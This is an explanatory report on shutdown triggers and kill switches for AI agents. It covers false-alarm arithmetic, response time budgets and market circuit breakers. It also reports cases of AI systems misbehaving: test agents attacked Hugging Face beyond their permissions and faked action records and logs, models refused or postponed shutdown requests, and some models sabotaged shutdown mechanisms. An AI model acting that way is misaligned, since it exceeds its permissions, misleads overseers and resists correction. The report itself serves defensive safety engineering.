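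| The agent drains a tank over six hours | Yes, but late | No | No | Only if it reads hours of commands together |
| A level sensor sticks at half full | No | Only if it compares the level with the flow | No, if the sensor keeps sending | Perhaps, if it notices that the level never changes |
| Demand is far higher than in any test | Only if pressure falls | Yes | No | Perhaps |

### How many false trips to expect

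The number of false trips depends mainly on how often the agent acts. One command every ten seconds is 3,153,600 commands a year. Suppose that one in a million is dangerous, or about three a year, and that a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous commands while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the safe ones. The expected errors are:

False trips a year = N × (1 − b) × f

Missed trips a year = N × b × m

Here N is the number of commands a year, b is the share that are dangerous, f is the share of safe commands that the monitor flags, and m is the share of dangerous commands that it misses. With these figures, the monitor misses a dangerous command about once every 32 years but causes about 3,150 false trips a year, or nearly nine a day. Only about one trip in a thousand is genuine. The monitor is accurate, but safe commands outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that even a tiny error rate on safe commands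 produces far more false trips than genuine ones.

If each false trip puts the conventional controller in charge for an hour, the agent is out of action for more than a third of the time. After a few hundred false alarms, an operator is also likely to restart the agent without checking, even when the alarm is correct.

To keep false trips to twelve a year, the company needs a false-alarm rate below about four per million, roughly 260 times lower than the monitor's 0.1%. It could raise the score at which the same monitor trips, but this would also let through dangerous commands with middling scores. If the scores of safe and dangerous commands follow two bell curves of equal width, a monitor with a threshold strict enough for twelve false trips a year catches only about 83% of dangerous commands, and the company would miss one about every two years.

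Real errors also cluster, which the formulas don't account for. A monitor that misreads the evening pattern of demand may flag every evening, and a single sensor fault can set off hundreds of flags in a row. Those hundreds may count as one trip, since the first shuts the agent off. Missed trips cluster too. If the monitor cannot recognise one type of dangerous command, it misses every command of that type, and this may not show in an average catch rate of 99%.

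### A mild first response and a stricter second test

The company can get a better trade-off by running a second test before shutting down. When the monitor flags a command, the program could hold the previous setting for ten seconds while the second test checks the command. This would happen about nine times a day, and nobody in the town would notice. The conventional controller would take over only if the second test confirmed the danger.

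Suppose the second test confirms the alarm for 0.3% of the safe commands that reach it and 98% of the dangerous ones. The combined false-alarm rate is 0.1% × 0.3%, or three per million, which gives about nine false trips a year. The combined catch rate is 99% × 98%, or about 97%, so the company misses a dangerous command about once in 11 years.

The next table adds costs, assuming that each false trip uses €30 of staff time and puts the system on the fallback for an hour, and that each missed command bursts a main, which costs €500,000. All the figures are illustrative.

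| Design | False trips a year | Missed trips | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, sensitive threshold | 3,150 | One in 32 years | €119,000 |
| One test, strict threshold | 12 | One in about 2 years | €274,000 |
| Mild response, then second test | 9 | One in 11 years | €47,000 |

The strict single test has almost as few false trips as the two-stage design, but it is the most expensive of the three because it misses far more dangerous commands. On the earlier figures, even the two-stage design costs more than the roughly €24,000 a year the agent saves, because the agent sends dangerous commands too often for a monitor to compensate. If a simple limit on commands first blocked nine out of ten of the dangerous ones, the expected cost of the two-stage design would fall to about €5,000, and the agent would be worth running.

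The calculation holds only if the two tests make different mistakes. A second language model reading the same text might well make the same mistakes as the first. A conventional simulation that calculates the pressure a command would cause in the pipes is a better choice. The company should also measure the second test's error rates on commands that the first test flagged, because those are harder to judge than ordinary ones.

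The mild response has to be safe while the second test runs, and the second test has to handle requests as fast as they arrive. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's remote staff could not keep up with the cars' requests. Some triggers should skip the second test. If the pressure is already outside its allowed range or the agent has stopped communicating, waiting for confirmation mostly wastes time.

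OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages of the company's own monitoring: small detectors, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. The detectors check the model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that use more compute. Starting with the test that uses the least compute makes it practical to check everything.

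### Why missed trips are hard to measure

The water company needs both error rates for its calculation, but on real agents the miss rate is harder to measure than the false alarm rate. Staff can count false alarms by reviewing what the monitor flags. To count misses, someone has to find the dangerous actions among everything the monitor let through. In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents that sends only suspicious interactions to people. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in open-ended real traffic.

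By October the company was evaluating its monitoring in three ways: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to get past the monitors. Each has a weakness. Recorded incidents are mostly ones that somebody noticed, simulated attacks may be easier or harder to detect than real ones, and audits of ordinary traffic may contain few or no dangerous actions.

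A buyer should therefore be wary of a monitor that comes with only one error rate. A useless monitor can score perfectly on either rate alone, since a trigger that fires on every command catches all the dangerous ones and a trigger that never fires has no false alarms. Both rates also need to be measured at the same threshold and on work like the buyer's own. A false-alarm rate measured on coding tasks is a poor guide to how the monitor would behave on pump settings.

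### How OpenAI missed the Hugging Face intrusion

These calculations assume that a monitor is running and that its flags lead to a stop. Neither was reliably true in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks compromised systems at Hugging Face while looking for the test answers. The table combines the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with two warnings that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, described in a letter to the company (Casar, 2026).

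| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and the internet | The leaders of the July response did not grasp how significant this was |
| June 27 | OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity | Testing continued |
| July 5 | The systems flagged activity again, after agents had overloaded an internal service | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
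| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible |
| July 19 | An OpenAI alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face | It disclosed its involvement the next day |

The agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by July 11. OpenAI's alert came eight days later, three days after Hugging Face had gone public and nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access on May 26. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI was unaware of the intrusion while it was happening.

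OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in these tests. The company had also deliberately run the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the models could do, so its least restricted agents ran without that monitoring.

A reasoning monitor would have had plenty of evidence to detect. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, then continued. Others refused to take part, but Casar notes that none of them alerted a human. According to his account of the published investigations, about 1,200 agents used the message board and some 700 joined the attack. Investigators also found that agents had faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs, which is a good reason for a monitor to collect its own evidence.

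OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging but probably overstates how well the monitors work, because the company had used the incident to improve its monitoring of exactly this kind of behaviour. OpenAI's post also does not report how many false alarms the monitors would have raised.

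A much simpler trigger might have worked earlier. Many of the test environments were supposed to have no internet access, so any outside connection from one of them was a clear breach and unlikely to be a false alarm. OpenAI had evidence of such a breach in late May. The larger failure seems to have been that warnings did not end the testing, which resumed after each one. The people who saw the early signs and the people who could have stopped the tests did not share the same understanding of what was happening.

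### The 30-minute rule and the move to automatic pausing

After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and testing that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models in the incident. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

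This rule puts the burden of proof in the right place by requiring a pause when there is doubt. Dangerous behaviour is rare, so most alerts are likely to be false, and tired staff will be tempted to dismiss them. However, the two periods together allow an hour of activity, which is far too long for a system that can do harm in seconds. The pause also depends on somebody answering the page. A fail-safe version would pause the activity automatically if the 30 minutes ran out without a response from staff.

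OpenAI says it aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with milder responses for lesser ones. It repeated the plan in a letter to House Democrats Casar and Doris Matsui. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) quotes the letter as saying engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) pointed out that the process still depended on people at that time.

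In an August letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), the legislators asked OpenAI 23 questions, including when it could have halted the intrusion and whether it had monitored the agents. In September, Casar called the reply insufficient. OpenAI had not released the logs, counted how often its models had reached the internet without permission, or committed to guardrails that would guarantee against a recurrence. It had neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests.

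No trigger can provide that guarantee, because every trigger misses something. The missing logs and counts are a more practical problem, because without them outsiders cannot work out how often OpenAI's monitors miss dangerous behaviour or check its claim that the current monitors would have caught the intrusion.

A second incident tested the new arrangements on September 20, when a research model got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the alert was in the most severe class, the 30-minute rule should have ended the run about two hours earlier. OpenAI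 paused training for a second time (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026).

Detection time had fallen from weeks to minutes, but the alert did not lead to a prompt stop, either automatic or manual. Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, connects alerts to stops more directly. Depending on the severity, the monitoring can raise an alert or pause a task itself. 凤凰网 reports that a task stops producing output at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the instruction. The system covers all of OpenAI's research tasks on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research.

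OpenAI can use a sensitive trigger for research because wrongly pausing a task wastes little more than computing time. Its public services have separate arrangements for taking models offline. A false alarm in those services could interrupt customers who have no fallback, so the same threshold could do much more damage.

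## Checking that the shutdown comes in time

A trigger that catches every dangerous command is useless if the pipe bursts before the conventional controller takes over. Engineers who protect chemical plants and cars check for this with a simple sum, which also shows whether a person could respond in time or only a machine is fast enough.

### The time budget

The hazard time is the time between a failure and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes. A shutdown comes in time if:

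detection time + decision time + time to reach the safe state < hazard time

Detection time runs from the failure until the trigger registers it. Decision time runs from then until a program or a person orders the shutdown. The last term ends when the equipment reaches its safe state, which can be long after the order.

Chemical engineers call the hazard time "process safety time", and carmakers call it "fault tolerant time interval". *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines the first as the period between a failure and the hazardous event "if the safety function is not performed", and adds that the protective system should be fast enough under worst-case conditions. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 defines the second as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *The Importance of Time*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog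 Devices, describes the two terms as similar and calls it unfortunate that the standards did not agree on one. The interval also determines how often a system has to check itself. Texas Instruments advises users of one of its microcontrollers to run the checks often enough for the chip to detect a fault and enter a safe state within the interval.

The sum needs a margin because every figure in it is uncertain. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) cites a common rule of thumb that a protective function should respond in less than half the process safety time. Dearden adds that the choice of half seems to be a judgement about how cautious to be.

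The hazard time may be little better than a guess. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), a paper on automotive practice, engineers can record definitively when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. Anyone reviewing a time budget should therefore ask how the hazard time was determined before checking the arithmetic.

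### The sum for the water network

Suppose the water agent wrongly orders a valve on the main to close. The valve takes 40 seconds to shut, but most of the flow stops in the last few seconds, causing a surge that bursts the pipe, so the hazard time is 40 seconds. The monitor takes five seconds to detect the problem and one to decide, and the conventional controller needs 20 to take over and move the valve to a safe position. The total is 26 seconds, so the shutdown passes with 14 seconds to spare. These figures, like the others for this network, are illustrative.

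The design still fails the rule of thumb, which allows only 20 seconds. The company could speed up the handover or fit a slower valve. If the valve took two minutes to close, the same 26 seconds would use less than a quarter of the hazard time, but the valve would also take longer to isolate a real burst.

If a person makes the decision instead of the automatic system and takes 90 seconds, the total rises to 115 seconds. Better sensors and quicker equipment can't make this shutdown come in time, because the decision alone takes more than twice the hazard time.

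The detection figure is easy to get wrong. The *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a refining trade magazine, separates the time a process takes to reach its trip point from the time left after that, and only the second part is available to the protective function. If the pressure in the main takes 15 seconds to reach the limit and the monitor needs another five to register it, detection takes 20 seconds and the total is 41. A designer who left out the first 15 seconds but still compared the result with 40 seconds would pass a system that acts too late.

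Measures against false trips also delay shutdown. If pressure readings arrive every 10 seconds and the monitor waits for two bad ones in a row, detection can take up to 20 seconds even if the pressure crosses the limit immediately.

Now suppose the agent also controls the pump that adds chlorine, and a wrong dose becomes harmful after two hours. A sensor detects the error within 10 minutes. An operator spends 20 minutes testing a sample and deciding what to do, then 15 minutes stopping the dose and diverting the affected water. The total is at most 45 minutes, less than half the hazard time. But if the company relied on a laboratory sample every four hours, even an instant automatic decision could come too late.

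| Case | Detect | Decide | Reach the safe state | Total | Hazard time | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve, automatic decision | 5 s | 1 s | 20 s | 26 s | 40 s | Yes |
| Valve, pressure slow to reach the limit | 20 s | 1 s | 20 s | 41 s | 40 s | No |
| Valve, person decides | 5 s | 90 s | 20 s | 115 s | 40 s | No |
| Chlorine, person decides | 10 min | 20 min | 15 min | 45 min | 2 h | Yes |
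| Chlorine, automatic decision on four-hourly samples | Up to 4 h | 1 s | 15 min | Over 4 h | 2 h | No |

An agent therefore needs a machine-speed shutdown for only some of its hazards. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, suits only slower hazards. Its Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to stop a task after receiving the instruction. In the valve example, that would leave five seconds for everything else.

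Some actions by software agents have almost no hazard time. If an agent emails customer records to a stranger, the harm occurs on delivery, and no shutdown can be fast enough. The only protection is to check the email before it leaves. This check avoids the time limit because the hazard time starts only when the action takes effect. The water company's ten-second hold for a second test works the same way, provided the valve has not begun to move.

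### How long people take to stop a machine

Recent incidents suggest that people can respond quickly and still stop a machine too late. Remote staff connected to the Cruise car within five seconds, too late to prevent the dragging, and OpenAI's September 2026 run continued for more than two hours after a person acknowledged the alert.

The best-documented case is that of Knight Capital, an American broker whose trading made up about a tenth of the volume in US-listed shares. This account follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

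In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of them. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched that function on. The function originally counted the shares bought or sold so that it would stop when it had filled an order. Knight had moved that counter in 2005 without retesting the function.

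When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for every minute of trading.

Knight's staff had warnings well before the opening. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At 9:30 senior employees saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also pooled positions from several sources, so the employees could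 not quickly tell where the large positions came from.

The technology team then looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those began to malfunction too. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

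Most of the 45 minutes was decision time, much of it spent on a diagnosis that wasn't needed to disconnect the system. An unnecessary handover does little harm, so the water company can avoid this delay by letting operators hand over to the conventional controller before they know what is wrong.

An automatic limit would have been much faster. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a stop linked to the account's $2 million limit would have triggered within about a second. That limit might have caused many false shutdowns, because the account routinely held unmatched trades. But even a $100 million limit would have triggered after about 40 seconds, and if losses grew in line with the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the system that failed.

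These cases do not show how long people typically take to respond, because they are single incidents and investigators mostly write up slow responses, since quick ones seldom end in disaster. The water company should time its own operators in unannounced drills, including at night, and measure until the equipment is safe.

The average response time in those drills would be the wrong figure to use. An operator might take 90 seconds in nine drills out of ten, and 15 minutes in the tenth after being called elsewhere in the building. The average would be under three minutes, but a design that allows five minutes would fail one time in ten.

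### The five-second pause of May 2010

Financial markets have the longest record of interruptions at machine speed. In the flash crash on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the prices of many American shares fell steeply and recovered within a very short time. The E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, fell with them. In the worst half-hour, ten times the usual number of E-minis changed hands, according to FIA, a futures industry association.

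At 2:45 p.m. an automatic mechanism at the exchange operator CME paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It was meant to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could submit orders but no trades went through, which gave buyers a chance to enter the market.

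The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal. But FIA also reports that the number of orders waiting near the market price stayed much lower than before, so the market was still fragile. An advisory committee to the regulators judged that the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short if major news caused the next fall, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a trade-press report.

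The five-second pause probably helped because the price had fallen faster than buyers could step in, and trading programs had time to correct that without human help. Most people could not have worked out what had happened in that time. We can't tell from a single event what the price would have done without the pause. Because the pause covered only the futures, regulators later introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. The current mechanism, limit up-limit down, replaced the first version in 2013.

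### The halts of August 24, 2015

The new mechanism had its hardest test on August 24, 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that it paused trading 1,278 times that day. More than 80% of the pauses involved exchange-traded products (mostly funds whose own shares trade on an exchange), according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*.

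A fund's price normally follows the prices of the shares it holds. That morning, many of those shares had not begun trading on the New York Stock Exchange, which opens stocks partly by hand on volatile days. Five minutes into the trading day, the exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks. Traders could not easily tell what the funds were worth, fund prices plunged, and the pauses followed. A precaution in one part of the market therefore helped trigger shutdowns in another. Something similar could happen in a company whose agents depend on each other's output, if stopping one makes the others look faulty.

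The same delay disabled the market-wide circuit breaker, which triggers when the S&P 500 falls 7%. The published index used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened, so it fell only 5.2%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces a summary by SEC staff, reports that the largest fund tracking the index fell 7.8% and the value of its holdings at live prices fell 8%.

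If the breaker had used live prices, it would have halted all trading for 15 minutes. It is less clear that its failure to trip harmed anyone. The fund reached its low by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40, so the halt would have outlasted the worst of the fall.

Exchanges and regulators made three main changes in the following years. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) describes them:

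- **A better reference price.** The mechanism compares each price with a reference price, which was sometimes inaccurate if a share had opened without a trade. After the exchanges corrected this in 2016, the number of pauses dropped significantly.
- **A slower restart.** Since November 2017, trading resumes only after the share's main exchange has held an auction to find a new price. The auction can run longer and accept a wider range of prices until buyers and sellers meet. Under the original proposal from the exchanges, which the SEC published, a pause continues even if this takes more than ten minutes.
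- **A steadier threshold.** The permitted band used to be twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day and then narrowed at 9:45. More than a fifth of all pauses and near-pauses came in the five minutes after that. The 2019 order removed the wider opening band.

The slower restart was a response to shares that resumed trading at a poor price and promptly halted again. An AI agent that restarts under the same conditions that stopped it will probably trip again too. The third change matters for any trigger with separate day and night limits. The water company can expect a cluster of false trips if it narrows its permitted pressure range all at once at a fixed hour rather than gradually.

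Removing the wider band also risked increasing the number of stocks that reached the edge of their band in the first 15 minutes, which past data suggested could rise from 1.3 to 5.5 a day. The exchanges expected traders to adjust their prices to the new limits. A water main will not adjust to new limits, so the water company should not discount a similar projection.

### Whether halts calm a market

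The evidence that limit up-limit down reduces short-lived price swings is fairly good but not entirely consistent. SEC staff found that it worked better than the earlier circuit breakers for individual shares, although the result depended on the method. The exchanges found fewer days on which they had to cancel several trades in the same stock. Another analysis instead found more pauses and more cancelled trades in smaller stocks. The SEC suggests that the inaccurate reference prices may explain that result, since the data predate the 2016 correction.

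Halts may also make matters worse. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts and push the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the usual example is China in January 2016. A new circuit breaker there paused trading for 15 minutes after the main index fell 5% and closed the market for the day after it fell 7%. On January 7 the index fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of the opening. The fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming, and the regulator suspended the mechanism that day. The magnet effect could explain this, but so could ordinary panic, which might have driven prices down just as far without a breaker.

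The newest American figures are in the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), which the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator produce together. The report counts "limit states", in which the best available price is at the edge of the band, and the trading pauses that follow if the price stays there.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit states | 75,217 | 97,195 | +29.2% |
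| Trading pauses | 8,787 | 10,763 | +22.5% |
| Share of limit states that became pauses | 11.7% | 11.1% | Nearly flat |

Nearly nine out of ten limit states therefore ended without a pause. Earlier studies found that over 90% ended in less than five seconds. These numbers don't resolve the dispute over the magnet effect, because a limit state begins only once the price has reached the band. A test would have to compare how prices move as they approach the band with how they move when there is no band.

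The committee concluded that the bands needed no recalibration, but its members were judging a mechanism they run. They have also proposed bands for overnight trading, when there are fewer buyers and sellers, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). These bands would generally extend 20% beyond two reference prices, the official closing price and a later one from evening trading, because either alone could be out of date. The exchanges accept that the bands may sometimes keep a price from reflecting real news, but consider the protection worth it.

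### What carries over to AI agents

The price band blocks trades outside it from the start, so the 15 seconds before a pause are fairly safe, and most alarms clear without further action. This combination of an immediate limit and a slower decision also suits autonomous AI systems, and the water agent's two-stage trigger already uses it.

Exchanges have advantages that the builder of an agent usually lacks. Each exchange controls its own venue, so once it halts a share, nobody can trade that share there, whereas an agent may have several routes to the outside world. The American market also has many venues, and they can halt a share together only because they all follow a common plan.

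Exchanges can also measure what they want to limit, because a price is an exact number. Few agents produce a single figure that shows whether they are behaving safely. Even such a figure can be out of date, as the index was in August 2015, so the water company's monitor should check the age of each reading as well as its value.

Exchanges can pause trading by default and decide later when to reopen, because trading can usually wait. But the water company needs its fallback running before the hazard time ends.

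Exchanges also have more than 10,000 pauses a year to learn from, so they can change a threshold and soon measure the effect. At nine false trips a year, the water company would need more than a thousand years to collect as many cases, so it has to get most of its evidence from deliberate tests.

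## Making sure the shutdown takes effect

A timely decision to stop an agent achieves nothing if the shutdown fails, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September 2026. Even a shutdown that works as designed can leave much of the agent running, because an agent's parts often sit on several machines belonging to different companies, and halting one part does not halt the others.

### Where to halt a running agent

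Perez identifies six sites at which someone can halt an agent:

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there achieves | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | The model produces no new output | Instructions the agent has already sent |
| The interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The agent loses that tool | The program, which may retry or turn to another tool |
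| The server that runs the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | The program stops | The model, for its other users; the program, if it starts again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The model stops answering requests | The program and any tool calls it has issued |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | The agent loses its computing power | Chips already in use, since export controls cover acquiring them, not running them |
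| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The equipment goes off | Effects in other systems; the logs may not survive |

The best place to stop the water agent is at its connection to the pumps. The water company owns that connection, so it can cut it without anyone's help and let the conventional controller take over. Cutting the power to the agent's server would also stop the agent from sending settings, but it could destroy the record of what the agent last did. An office agent with forty tools is harder to stop this way, because the company has to close forty interfaces or route them all through one point that it controls.

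Many servers run software that automatically restarts a crashed program, so the shutdown has to turn that software off as well as halt the agent. The agent may also have launched sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that these can keep running unseen after their parent has stopped, and says the stop signal should pass down to them. Digital keys can help enforce this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that if every sub-agent's key derives from its parent's, revoking the parent's key invalidates the rest.

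Stopping some systems requires several firms to act together. Perez found no law that provides for a halt at several sites at once, or that obliges firms sharing a deployment to help each other stop it. He compares the problem with the Conficker computer worm, which spread from November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers had to cooperate to contain it, and one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A water company can at least specify in its contracts who will stop what, how fast, and whom to call at night.

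### Stop functions that report success too early

Many developers build the agent's program on a framework, ready-made software with functions for cancelling a run, setting a time limit or pausing for a person's approval. An operator who uses one of these functions will naturally assume that nothing further happens. Khan tested six widely used open-source frameworks in *Stop Means Stop* (2026) and found that this assumption did not fully hold for any of them.

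All six could report a cancellation and then let an action already under way take effect. Five of the six can pause for a person's approval before an action, but in each of these five, the pause held back one action while another from the same step went ahead, so part of the step had already happened by the time the person rejected it.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. When Khan had real models drive unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, but the tasks were written to make this possible. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear. Builders should still test for it, since a new model or tool could change the order in which the agent works.

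Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through before it affects anything. After a cancellation, the gate rejects whatever the framework still sends. It blocked every violation he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. The gate is reliable only if the agent has no route around it, which is easier to ensure when the agent's only connection is a cable to a pumping station than when it has open internet access.

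### What no halt can undo

Halting the agent at any of the six sites prevents further changes but does not undo those already made. A completed payment remains in the bank's records, and a delivered message remains on the recipient's computer. An order the agent has placed will also proceed, because the supplier has no reason to know that the agent has stopped.

Perez proposes limiting what an agent can make irreversible before a stop takes effect. For specified actions, the law could require a delay before an instruction takes final effect, by holding transfers before settlement, keeping deletions recoverable or delaying the release of messages. He would require this only for actions whose potential harm justifies the delay, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

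The delay before an action takes effect has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a problem. Suppose an agent sends 20 payments an hour and staff take 90 minutes to discover that it is paying the wrong accounts. If the bank holds each payment for two hours, staff can cancel all 30. If it holds them for half an hour, the first 20 have already gone through. Water companies can similarly hold treated water in a tank for a few hours before it enters the mains, which leaves time to divert a bad batch.

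The agent's log may not show the outcome of some actions. For these, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends also recording the permission the agent used for each request, so that later decisions can account for effects that may already have occurred. If the agent had permission to buy one replacement pump and it is unclear whether the order went through, the agent's successor should treat that permission as used until someone has checked with the supplier.

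### Asking the agent to stop

The simplest way to stop an agent is to send it a message telling it to stop. Because the agent has the context of its task, it can leave its work in good order. But this method works only if the model responds to the message as the operator intended, whereas cutting the connection to the pumps works regardless of the model's output.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models comply with shutdown requests. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at a chosen point, inserted a shutdown request and noted what the model did next. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (hard command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). They planned 63,000 tests, combining 50 tasks or sessions from each source with six kinds of request,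 ten insertion points and seven models.

The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature showing that the request came from a trusted operator. The study counts postponing, refusing or carrying on with the task as non-compliance, and the table gives the share of responses that did any of these.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
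| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

These figures understate how often a request fails to produce a stop, because they leave out responses that neither registered a stop nor continued the task, such as empty or malformed replies. When those are included, about 3% of requests on SWE-bench and SWE-chat and nearly 10% on Terminal-Bench produced no stop. Fable 5 had no non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench but failed to register a stop 6% of the time. Some of these cases are probably formatting mistakes, but they still leave the agent running, as a refusal would.

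The rates also depended on the wording. In the SWE-chat sessions, Qwen's non-compliance rate was 18% for plain requests to stop but only 1% for notices that the task had been cancelled. In the same sessions, 61% of all non-compliant responses came after the signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine. The reasons models gave included the priority of the task, the wish to finish work that was nearly done, and doubts about the request.

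The tests replayed recordings and blocked the models' commands, so a registered stop does not prove that a live process would have ended. All the tasks involved software, and the study did not examine whether an agent would try to prevent anyone from sending a request. Other models, acting as judges, rated most of the benchmark transcripts as very likely to be tests, and the agents may have behaved differently if they also recognised the tests. Experiments designed to put models under pressure have produced much higher rates. Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues of more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs.

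A failure rate of even 1% is high if a shutdown request is the only way to stop something dangerous, but it is acceptable if a forced stop follows the request. If the hazard allows a ten-second delay, the water company could ask its agent to shut down, give it ten seconds to record its unfinished work, and then cut the connection regardless of its reply.

### Telling a genuine stop command from a false one

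An agent that obeys every stop request is also easy to disrupt. Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests in which the requests arrived as plain text, without signatures. They also planted requests in files and query results that the agent read during its task, and the correct response to these was to carry on. They count unregistered responses as non-compliant in the plain-text tests but not in the main ones, so for both, the table below gives the share of genuine requests that produced no registered stop.

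| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | No stop, signature available | No stop, plain text | Wrongly stopped on a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

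Six of the seven models stopped more reliably when they could check a signature. DeepSeek did much worse, possibly because the signature protocol gave it more ways to answer in the wrong format. In the plain-text tests, the models that obeyed genuine requests most readily also tended to obey the planted ones. These figures are rough because each model received only 32 requests. The study reports planted requests only for the version without signatures, so it doesn't show how many of these false stops signatures would have prevented.

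Perez describes a similar case outside the laboratory, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to the owner's. He concludes that systems independent of the agent should authenticate the command, check that the sender has authority to give it, and carry it out.

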